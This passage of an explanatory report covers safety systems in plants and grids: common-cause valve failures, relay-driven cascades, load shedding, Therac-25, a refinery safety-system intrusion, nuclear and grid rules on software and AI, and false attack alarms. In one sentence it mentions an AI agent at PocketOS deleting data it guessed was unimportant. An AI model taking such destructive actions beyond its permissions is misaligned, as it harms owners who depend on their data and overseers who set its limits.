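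Owners can check for this by counting how often the safety system acts. A rise from once a decade to once a year might take several years to notice, so they would find out sooner by also recording how often the temperature comes within a few degrees of the limit.

### When backups fail together

Adding a second valve protects the plant less than multiplying the two valves' average failure probabilities suggests. Suppose a valve develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and engineers test it and repair any faults at intervals of *T*. The chance of a hidden fault is near zero just after a test and grows until the next one, so the valve fails on about λ*T*/2 of demands. With two valves tested at the same times, either of which can stop the flow, both fail on about (λ*T*)²/3 of demands if their faults are independent. Multiplying the averages gives only (λ*T*)²/4, because it ignores that both valves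 are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before a test.

But bad grease, corrosion or one technician's mistake can disable both valves. This is a common-cause failure. If a fraction β of the faults have a shared cause, the probability that both valves fail is roughly

(λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

In a worked example from the 61508 Association, each valve's failure rate multiplied by the time between tests (λ*T*) is about 0.018, and 10% of failures have a cause that affects both valves (β). One valve would fail about 0.9% of the times it is needed. Two valves would both fail about 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, but shared causes raise that to 0.1%. The second valve therefore cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about 9, instead of more than 80.

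The complete system in the example has three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. In the first calculation, it fails once in 777 demands. When the calculation allows for more shared faults among the sensors and for tests that miss some faults, the same equipment fails once in 295 demands.

Evidence from working plants supports the more pessimistic assumptions. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20% for the main types of safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5% to 12%, which would roughly double the chance that both valves in the example fail. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures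 in certain types of equipment. Hauge and colleagues still concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

Software can create a different kind of common cause, one that makes many plants need their safety systems at the same time. Suppose 50 plants use the same optimiser, and a faulty update pushes all of them past their limits one night. If each safety system independently fails on 0.5% of demands, the chance that at least one fails that night is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. At the old rate of one demand per plant every ten years, the 50 plants together would average about one accident every 40 years.

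Even if every safety system works, 50 plants shut down together. If each draws 40 megawatts, the grid suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of demand, and the plants' customers lose 50 suppliers. Separate safety systems keep each plant from exploding, but they don't protect anyone who depends on its output. The owners could limit both dangers by installing updates at a few plants first and waiting before updating the rest.

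### Relays and the rest of the grid

Protective relays on a grid serve much the same purpose as safety instrumented systems in a plant. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator and, when they indicate danger, acts within a fraction of a second to open a circuit breaker.

A relay protects equipment by disconnecting it, but the rest of the grid then has to operate without it. When a relay opens an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. Many relays detect a short circuit by dividing voltage by current, because a fault lowers the voltage and raises the current. A severe overload does the same. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, the ratio drops by 40%, which can be enough to trip the relay. In August 2003, the uncontrolled cascade in North America began when a relay opened a heavily loaded line in Ohio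 that had no short circuit. In Iberia, relays disconnected power plants because the voltage was high, which raised it further.

Relays can enlarge a power shortage, as they did in the British power cut of 9 August 2019. After lightning struck a line, about 500 megawatts of small generators disconnected because of their "loss of mains" protection, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. This protection switches off a generator when its local network is cut off from the main grid, because the generator might otherwise keep wires live while crews repair them. Many of the relays treated a fast change in frequency as a sign of separation, and the older ones tripped at 0.125 hertz per second. A sudden loss of 1.5 gigawatts can lower the frequency twice as fast, which is enough to trip those relays without any separation.

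The owners could have made these relays less sensitive. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system frequency event* simulated the event and found that better compliance with the latest guidance on relay settings could have avoided the need to disconnect any customers.

### Load shedding, step by step

When generators and reserves can't stop the frequency from falling, automatic load shedding disconnects customers in blocks. In continental Europe it starts at 49 hertz and can disconnect about 45% of demand by the time the frequency falls to 48 hertz. In Britain it starts at 48.8 hertz and can disconnect about half of demand by 48 hertz.

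Suppose British demand is 30 gigawatts and the grid is 3 gigawatts short. At 48.8 hertz, relays at substations disconnect 5% of demand, or 1.5 gigawatts. This halves the shortage, so the frequency falls about half as fast. If it still reaches the next threshold, relays disconnect a second block. If that block is also 1.5 gigawatts, supply matches demand and the frequency stops falling. Reserves can then bring it back to 50 hertz.

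UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019* explains that only the first of Britain's nine blocks disconnected that day. The disconnection worked, but less efficiently than planned. The UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) reports that the relays cut off about 973 megawatts of demand, but about 600 megawatts of small generators also disconnected at that point. The net relief was only about 350 megawatts. The frequency was normal again within five minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power within 45 minutes, but the railways took much longer to recover.

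Some of the relief is wasted because relays cut off a whole local line, including its solar panels and any batteries that are helping the grid. *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us*, a Cambridge working paper, argues that operators can no longer treat small generators simply as reduced demand. As more generation moves to homes and local networks, disconnecting a block meant to remove 5% of demand may remove much less.

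Load shedding would protect a grid if a faulty program started hundreds of thousands of car chargers at once and kept them running. It is less suited to batteries that keep switching between charging and discharging. If batteries wrongly charge at 1.5 gigawatts, relays may disconnect the same amount of household demand. If the batteries then stop charging, the grid has a surplus of 1.5 gigawatts, and the disconnected households can't be reconnected automatically to absorb it. Operators would have to rely on power stations reducing their output.

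### Barriers that were missing or switched off

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when a designer removes hardware interlocks. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and decided not to carry over all of this hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the 11 machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

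*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the Therac-20, an earlier radiation therapy machine, had related software faults that nobody noticed because its interlocks prevented injuries. The manufacturer, AECL, left software errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. It also told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the hospital found no electrical fault and returned the machine to service on 7 April. The machine gave another patient an overdose four days later. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards.

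According to Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery*, intruders reached the safety system of a refinery in 2017, which the British government said was in Saudi Arabia. According to the allegations against a Russian programmer in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while the refinery appeared to run normally. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

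The shutdowns are evidence that a safety system can fail safely even after someone tampers with it. They are weaker evidence that it would do so again, because the intruders apparently made a mistake. People carried out this attack on purpose, whereas software agents reacting to each other would have no reason to target a safety system. But an agent with excessive permissions on the same network could change the safety system's settings by accident, much as the agent at PocketOS deleted data it had guessed was unimportant.

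Plants more often lose their protection through ordinary decisions. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an explosion that injured 29 people at a plant with several layers of protection. Operators had put the pressure control in manual mode to push a thick slurry through before it solidified. The high-pressure interlock was on bypass, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked after opening. The site routinely switched off safeguards to keep production going.

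The pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, had no automatic shutdown layer, according to IChemE's *LOPA Introduction*. Its managers had also switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service.

At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, petrol overflowed from a tank in December 2005 and exploded, injuring 43 people. British investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck, so the alarms that relied on it did not sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock that held it in its working position, because they didn't understand what the padlock was for.

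Given these cases, an optimiser that often triggers the safety system is more dangerous than the calculation of accident rates suggests. Every shutdown costs money, so if the optimiser makes shutdowns ten times as frequent, it also gives staff ten times as many reasons to bypass the safety system. The system would then be needed more often and be more likely to fail each time.

### From separate wiring to shared networks

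Older safety systems typically had their own wiring, computers and engineering tools, often from a different supplier than the control system. The 61508 Association describes how plants gradually moved away from this separation. They first added a simple data link between the two systems, then put both on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both. In 2017 the association found such integrated systems "increasingly prevalent". Few designs at that time ran control and safety functions in the same computer.

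One advantage of programmable safety systems is that they can check themselves continuously and report a broken sensor before it is needed. Their electronics are also very reliable. In the association's worked example, the electronics account for less than 0.2% of the system's total failure probability, while the valves account for about 81%. To reduce random breakdowns, a plant should therefore spend money on valves and better tests before it returns to older electronics.

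But the example covers only random hardware failures, not the chance that an engineer programmed the wrong limit or that someone changed the program over the network. The association acknowledges that security risks increase with integration and that a shared workstation is a particular problem. The Saudi refinery case suggests that this risk is real, though we can't tell from one known case how often it leads to harm.

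In *The Therac-25* (2017), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises companies in many industries for still replacing hardware backups with software, or keeping the hardware but letting software control it. She also distrusts calculated probabilities. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such a calculation to argue that the accident couldn't happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme had certified.

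Her criticism applies only partly to the integrity levels. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes design and testing methods rather than relying on a failure rate alone. But Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, and careful programming doesn't help if the requirement is wrong. The probabilities are still useful for comparing two valves or choosing a test schedule, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a plant's software is safe.

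AI makes such requirements harder to write, because engineers can't list in advance everything a trained model might do. HSE's guidance already treated using a learning system for direct process control as "novel". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also warns that tighter coupling increases the risk of cascading failure, and that problems can grow before operators notice when AI directly influences control.

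CISA recommends that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. This works only if the older controls still function and staff still know how to use them, and CISA expects heavy reliance on AI to erode those skills.

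## What does the law let software decide in nuclear plants and power grids?

Most laws that govern nuclear plants and power grids don't mention AI. They regulate protection systems, networks and staff, whatever software a company uses. Some rules limit what the software can do without a person or which equipment it can reach. Others only require the owner to test and document it. US nuclear plants face strict limits on both what software can do and what it can reach. North American grid standards set looser limits and leave out most small devices. The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly, but its duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

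### Reactor protection systems

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as coolant pressure and shuts the reactor down when one of them passes a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes engineering standards for these systems binding by adopting them in its regulations. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), plants with construction permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 must meet IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Later applicants must meet IEEE 603, while older plants may follow the terms of their original licences.

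Under IEEE 603, no single failure may stop the protection system from working, and a fault in the plant's ordinary controls must not disable it. Its duplicate channels must be independent of each other. Once a shutdown starts, the system must complete it, and the equipment returns to normal only after a person deliberately resets it. A plant owner could therefore use an AI program to plan maintenance or suggest a power level, but couldn't give the program a connection that let it cancel a shutdown.

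The standard allows software inside the protection system, which creates a risk of common-cause failure. If four channels run the same program, one bad input can disable all four. The NRC has had a policy on such failures since 1993. Its staff asked for more freedom to use risk estimates when judging a design, and the commissioners agreed, as Veil describes in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

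The NRC's current policy, set out in *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, requires an applicant to identify the software faults that could disable several channels at once. The applicant must then show that each fault can be prevented, that the plant could cope with it, or that it adds little to the risk. If it can't do this for a serious fault, it must provide a "diverse means", which is another way to protect the reactor that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. If a program freezes when a pressure reading goes out of range, for example, a separate analogue circuit could qualify, but another copy of the program would not. A second AI model from a different supplier might not qualify as a backup for the first if the two had similar training data.

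The policy also requires separate displays and switches in the main control room, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand if the digital system fails. An applicant may propose an alternative if the plant would be as safe. NRC staff apply the policy when they review applications, so it affects owners through their licences even though it is not a regulation.

In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which would make the core of this policy a regulation. Designers would have to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function, but the detailed methods for doing so would remain guidance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 30 October 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

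### Operators and isolated networks

At existing US plants, binding regulations allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly change a reactor's power. While the reactor is running, one licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. Anyone who uses other equipment that could affect the power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. In practice, these rules have also kept grid dispatchers from changing a reactor's output by remote signal. A price spike that triggers thousands of batteries therefore can't raise the output of one of these reactors unless an operator agrees.

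Another binding regulation, in force since 2009, requires plants to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergencies against cyberattack. NRC guidance and the security plans that the agency approves for each plant prescribe a network layout, though the regulation itself doesn't. Plants typically put their most important systems behind one-way links, which let data out and physically can't carry anything back. An AI program on the company's office network could study the reactor's measurements but would have no path to send a command. Staff can still carry in a bad file on a laptop or memory stick, so plants need controls on those too. In June 2026 the NRC proposed revising its security rules to offer options for new reactor designs and digital systems.

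The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles on AI in September 2024. They recommend judging each use of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. By that test, a program that sorts maintenance records needs far less scrutiny than one that can operate safety equipment. They also advise developers to apply established safety engineering, consider how staff will work with the AI, and manage the system throughout its life. The principles are not binding and don't change what any licence allows.

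### Small reactors run from a distance

The United States is relaxing the requirement to have people on site for new reactor designs. A set of regulations called Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Developers can choose Part 53 instead of the older rules. The NRC wrote those largely for big water-cooled plants, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

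PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists smaller crews and remote operation among the options under Part 53. It also describes a new category, "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", for reactors that can get through an accident without an operator's help. Their staff can work under a general licence, so the NRC doesn't have to examine and license each person. The case for fewer staff rests mainly on physics, such as a small core that cools itself after shutdown, rather than on software that makes better decisions than an operator.

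Part 53 also lets a reactor adjust its output to the needs of the grid, as long as demands for power can't endanger safe operation, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). A faulty market program could therefore affect such a reactor through prices. It might make the reactor raise and lower its output too often, which would wear out equipment and disturb the grid. But the owner has to show that the reactor would stay within its safety limits.

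A second proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. The NRC says it would permit designs and procedures for "off site or autonomous operation", with staffing suited to such operation. The proposal appeared on 1 May, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the agency specifically invited comments on remote and autonomous operation until 15 June. A presidential order required the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November (NRC, 2026). It had not done so by late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that a different rule, on reusing test data from other government departments, was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

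"Autonomous" in these rules needn't mean AI, since simple automatic controls could run a reactor that holds one power level for years. The larger concern is that Part 57 encourages companies to use the same operating programs across a whole fleet. If one centre supervised twenty 5-megawatt reactors and a bad update shut them all down, the loss of 100 megawatts would barely affect a large grid, but it would immediately affect a remote mine or military base that depended on one of the reactors. The centre's staff would also have twenty problems to handle at once, much as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

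### What grid operators may automate

NERC's reliability standards become binding in the United States once FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards apply to companies that plan, own or operate the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations.

One standard requires the desks that run the grid in real time to be staffed by people who have earned a NERC certificate by passing an exam, so a company can't replace the operator with an AI system. But the standard doesn't limit what certified operators may automate. For decades, conventional software has adjusted power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady, without anyone approving each change. An operator could also accept an AI's recommendations all day, and no standard sets a minimum time for checking them.

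Rules for automatic protection schemes are tighter. A remedial action scheme detects a condition that engineers have defined in advance, such as the loss of two particular lines, and responds by disconnecting a generator or some customers. The regional coordinator must review the scheme before it goes into service. The owner generally has to show that the grid would stay within its limits if the scheme operated by mistake or one of its components failed. Planners re-examine it at least every five years, and a change in how it works requires a new review. A trained model would fit poorly into this process because engineers can't fully list its behaviour in advance, and each retraining might count as a change.

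NERC's cybersecurity standards require important control centres and plants to keep their control systems inside an electronic perimeter and allow through only traffic for which they have recorded a reason. People who log in from outside must go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. A company could let an outside AI service through the perimeter, but only by a route it had approved and documented.

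None of these standards permits or forbids AI by name, because NERC generally specifies what result is required and which company is responsible, and lets the owner choose the technology. The standards can therefore cover software that didn't exist when NERC wrote them, but nobody has to test an AI adviser for faults specific to AI, such as invented measurements. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expect standards to fall behind its adoption.

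### Devices below the thresholds

NERC's standards apply above certain sizes. The main thresholds for generation and load shedding are below. A megavolt-ampere (MVA) is roughly a megawatt.

| Equipment | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Single generator connected at 100 kilovolts or more | 20 MVA | Reliability standards |
| Plant with several units, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | 75 MVA | Reliability standards |
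| Solar, wind or battery plant connected at 60 kilovolts or more | 20 MVA | Registration with NERC and some of the standards |
| Automatic load shedding under one control system | 300 megawatts | Stronger cybersecurity rules |
| Power plant, or control centre for several plants | 1,500 megawatts | Stronger cybersecurity rules |

Individual home batteries and car chargers fall below all of these thresholds, and the federal law behind the standards also excludes local distribution networks. The home batteries that together supplied 535 megawatts in California in 2025 had about seven times the output that brings an ordinary multi-unit plant under the standards. NERC's standards usually don't require a company that controls such devices to employ certified operators or keep its control software inside a security perimeter. States and local utilities set conditions for connecting the devices,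 but these mostly cover how an inverter responds to voltage and frequency, not who may send it commands. Britain plans to license the larger companies that control such devices.

Like Britain's planned licences, the 1,500-megawatt threshold applies to each company separately. Three companies that each control 1,400 megawatts of batteries may all face weaker cybersecurity rules, yet an error in forecasting software they share could affect all 4,200 megawatts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't prevent this, because cybersecurity rules don't restrict legal trades.

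NERC's standards mostly don't cover the local networks where AI has gained the most authority, such as Entergy Louisiana's. Lighter rules are reasonable there as long as mistakes stay local, but many utilities may buy the same product, and a flaw in it could then affect many networks at once.

Regulators recently lowered the threshold for solar, wind and battery plants to 20 MVA, after NERC had records of several faults in which many solar farms cut their output together. NERC might have to wait for a similar incident involving household devices before it acts on them, unless states act first.

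### Official advice on AI in control systems

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners covers all kinds of critical infrastructure and is more specific about AI than the nuclear and grid rules. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions, but it is voluntary and doesn't override any law. An insurer or court could still cite it after an accident.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If an AI system changes control logic as it runs, owners should add points where a person has to step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They should also decide in advance how poor the AI's results can get before the plant returns to conventional software. Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety even when they use AI.

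The advice on connections is that the plant should send data out to the AI, much as nuclear plants do, so that the AI needs no permanent access to the control network. This suits a program that predicts when a pump will wear out, but it can't work for a system like Yokogawa's, which has to send instructions back to the valves. Systems of that kind have the greatest need for the limits on authority.

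CISA and its partners also want owners to check whether the industrial devices they buy have AI built in, as some now do, and these may need an internet connection to work. Their guidance says contracts should require suppliers to disclose these features and let the operator switch them off. It also says logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can tell them from a person's. The guidance gives owners no legal right to these contract terms, so a small utility may not get them.

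### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies some AI as "high-risk", including safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, test their accuracy, keep technical documentation and design them so that people can oversee them and intervene. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act doesn't require approval of every action the AI takes or bar AI from control networks.

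The rules were due to apply from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable the most important practical change.

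Many systems will be exempt even then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the rules won't apply to AI already in use before that date unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company therefore has a reason to install a system in November 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterwards, even if a later version would be safer.

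The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the infrastructure category narrowly. It covers an AI system only if the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and is used by a company that its government has officially designated as critical. Safety systems inside nuclear plants are excluded because other laws cover them. The general principles in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

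Some of the Commission's examples don't make clear what separates high-risk AI from the rest. A program that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is high-risk. The Commission says a program that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because it is only one precaution among several and a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. That reasoning doesn't account for missed warnings. FirstEnergy's alarm program couldn't operate any equipment either, but when it failed to warn operators in 2003, they lost time they needed.

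In another example, similar to the Dutch oscillations, an AI system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes and market players act on its forecasts. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead them and affect the grid's stability. It would still not classify the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. The Act's high-risk rules would therefore not cover the kind of AI most likely to cause trouble through prices.

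The draft treats connected AI agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a safety function among several agents. This would cover a team of agents that one company configures for a gas plant, but not rival companies' trading programs, because no supplier intended their combined effect.

### The case against the rules

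Many engineers and companies complain that such rules delay tools that would make plants and grids safer. When the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules in July 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies". Critics of the 1993 policy on software failures said it reflected the digital technology of its time, and that the aviation, car and chemical industries had since found good ways to analyse such failures without always installing a second, different system.

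This delay has occurred in nuclear plants. No operating US plant had converted its reactor protection to a fully digital system until Oconee, in South Carolina, did so in 2011. Other plants kept analogue equipment that was getting harder to repair and lacked the self-checks of digital systems. The 2023 revision addresses part of the criticism by letting applicants rely on measures other than a second system if they can show that those measures are adequate.

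The complaint is weaker for tools that only advise. NERC's standards don't stop a utility from using an AI assistant, and the EU's draft guidelines leave most forecasting and maintenance tools out of the high-risk category. If utilities are slow to adopt such tools, the more likely reasons are cost, doubts about accuracy or a lack of skilled staff. Stewart and colleagues see risks in refusing AI, but they also warn that early adopters will suffer from poor installations and immature products, which could compromise safety on a grid.

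Regulators could reduce the delay without giving up control by letting new software run alongside the old system for a year with no authority over equipment. Engineers would compare what the new software would have done with what the plant needed, including during faults. A year might contain few real emergencies, so they would also have to test the software on simulated ones.

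## Could a civilian digital failure be mistaken for an attack?

Interlocks, relays and regulations limit what software can do to equipment, but they can't stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack and responding with force. No known civilian software failure has led to a military clash this way. But US officials have wrongly blamed foreign hackers for a broken pump, and computer faults have sent bomber crews to their aircraft. None of these false alarms involved AI.

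Suppose countries A and B are in a naval standoff when the power fails around A's main naval base. The cause is an oscillation among trading programs, but nobody knows that yet. A's officials suspect B, and ministers want an answer within hours. Investigators find B's spying software on the power company's office network, where it may have been for a year. As a precaution, A sends its ships to sea and disconnects the office network. B knows it did not cause the blackout. It sees the fleet leave just as its spying software stops reporting, concludes that A may be preparing to strike, and puts its forces on alert.

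An emergent failure, in which many companies' programs have all worked as intended, would be especially hard to explain in time. No company would know that it had anything to admit, and investigators would have to combine records from all of them. CrowdStrike identified its own faulty update within hours in 2024, but the expert panel on the Iberian blackout took about eleven months to publish its final report.

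### A pump, a laptop and a blackout

On 8 November 2011, a repairman investigating a burnt-out water pump near Springfield, Illinois, noticed that someone had logged in to the control system from Russia in June (Zetter, 2011, *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*). The username belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Two days later, a state intelligence centre reported that an intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out. The report leaked, and the press described the incident as the first time a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure.

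The federal team for industrial cybersecurity, ICS-CERT, learned of the claim on 16 November and sent investigators. On 23 November it announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no intrusion and that no customers had been affected. Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia when the utility phoned to ask for help. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a quick call to him would have settled the matter. The correction took 13 days. According to RFE/RL, a Senate inquiry later found that the state centre and a federal intelligence office had kept spreading the claim after the FBI found it baseless.

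The Vermont false alarm came at a tenser moment. On 29 December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in its elections and gave companies a list of signs of Russian hacking. The Vermont utility Burlington Electric began checking for them the next morning. When an employee opened Yahoo's website on a laptop, the utility detected suspicious traffic, isolated the machine and alerted the authorities. At about eight that evening, the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. Within about two hours the state's governor and one of its senators had condemned the supposed attack, according to WNPR.

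The laptop had no connection to the grid's controls, and the Post corrected its story the next day. On 2 January it reported that investigators were finding no link to any Russian government effort against the utility (Seven Days, *Post Walks Back Burlington Electric Hacking Story*, 2017). In both Illinois and Vermont, people found an odd connection because they were looking for one, and they didn't know how often such connections appear on a healthy network.

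After the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025, officials kept the possibility of an attack open without accusing anyone. The next day, Red Eléctrica said it had found no intrusion at its control centre (Clark and Weise, 2025, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*). The same day, a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry because the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was one possibility (Audiencia Nacional, 2025). The judge also pointed to Russian attacks on Ukraine's power supply and made the inquiry secret (The Insider, 2025, *Spain declares blackout investigation over suspected cyberattack "secret"*). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to exclude any hypothesis, while the president of the European Council saw no sign of a cyberattack (World Economic Forum, 2025).

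More than two weeks after the blackout, Spain's energy minister told parliament that there was no indication of an attack on the system operator, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Hundreds of power plants and local networks remained possible targets. Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports that the judge closed the case only in January 2026. By then he had studied all the technical reports he had requested and ruled out computer terrorism absolutely, according to El Cronista. Spain had time to investigate because it wasn't in a military standoff and nobody had to decide on a response that night.

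### False missile warnings

Military officers have had far less time to tell a failure from an attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Test software simulating such an attack had got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president aboard. Radars and satellites showed no attack, so commanders called off the alert, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

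Five days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably read about it in the American press. It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the aircraft at the time.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious false alarms. NORAD continually sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the lines worked. On 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened next.

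| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | A duty controller orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD says that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
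| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's command centre, whose own display now shows missiles, calls a conference |
| 2:49 | It raises the conference to a higher level |
| 2:51 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers in the command centres stopped the alert using data from satellites and radars that didn't depend on the faulty message. This took them 33 minutes, even though they could see some of that data from the beginning. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missiles appeared again and the crews went back to their aircraft. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Fixing the chip, the testing procedures and the test facility cost more than $16 million.

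Sources disagree on the date of the false alarm that came closest to reaching President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken with a report of 2,200 missiles and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

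Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Tension was high, and ground radars could not yet have confirmed or refuted the warning. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Even if he had judged it real, at least three higher levels of command would have assessed it, and Soviet forces planned to launch only after nuclear explosions on their own territory.

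Petrov's reasoning would not have helped if his screen had shown 2,000 missiles, as the American screens did. It is also little use for judging a power cut, because a small, deniable cyberattack is what an official would expect from a hostile state. Radar can't show that a blackout is accidental. However, a government has hours or days to respond to a blackout, and it can usually still respond after waiting.

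### How likely is it that an outage is an attack?

If accidents cause *a* major outages a year and attacks cause *k*, the probability that a given outage is an attack is

*k*/(*a* + *k*).

The table assumes 10 accidental outages a year, or 30 if software failures become more common. It assumes one attack every ten years in calm times and a rate of five a year during a crisis. The last column adds a clue such as a login from the rival country. The table assumes investigators find such a clue after 90% of attacks and 30% of accidents, so finding one triples the odds that the outage was an attack.

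| Situation | Accidents a year | Attacks a year | Probability of attack | With a suspicious login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 3% |
| Calm, more accidents | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1% |
| Crisis | 10 | 5 | 33% | 60% |
| Crisis, more accidents | 30 | 5 | 14% | 33% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A clue as weak as the one in Illinois barely changes the estimated probability of an attack in calm times, but in a crisis it raises that probability above 50%. The crisis contributes more to that estimate than the clue does, so officials who already believe that the rival is about to attack will judge an attack highly probable on almost no evidence from the outage.

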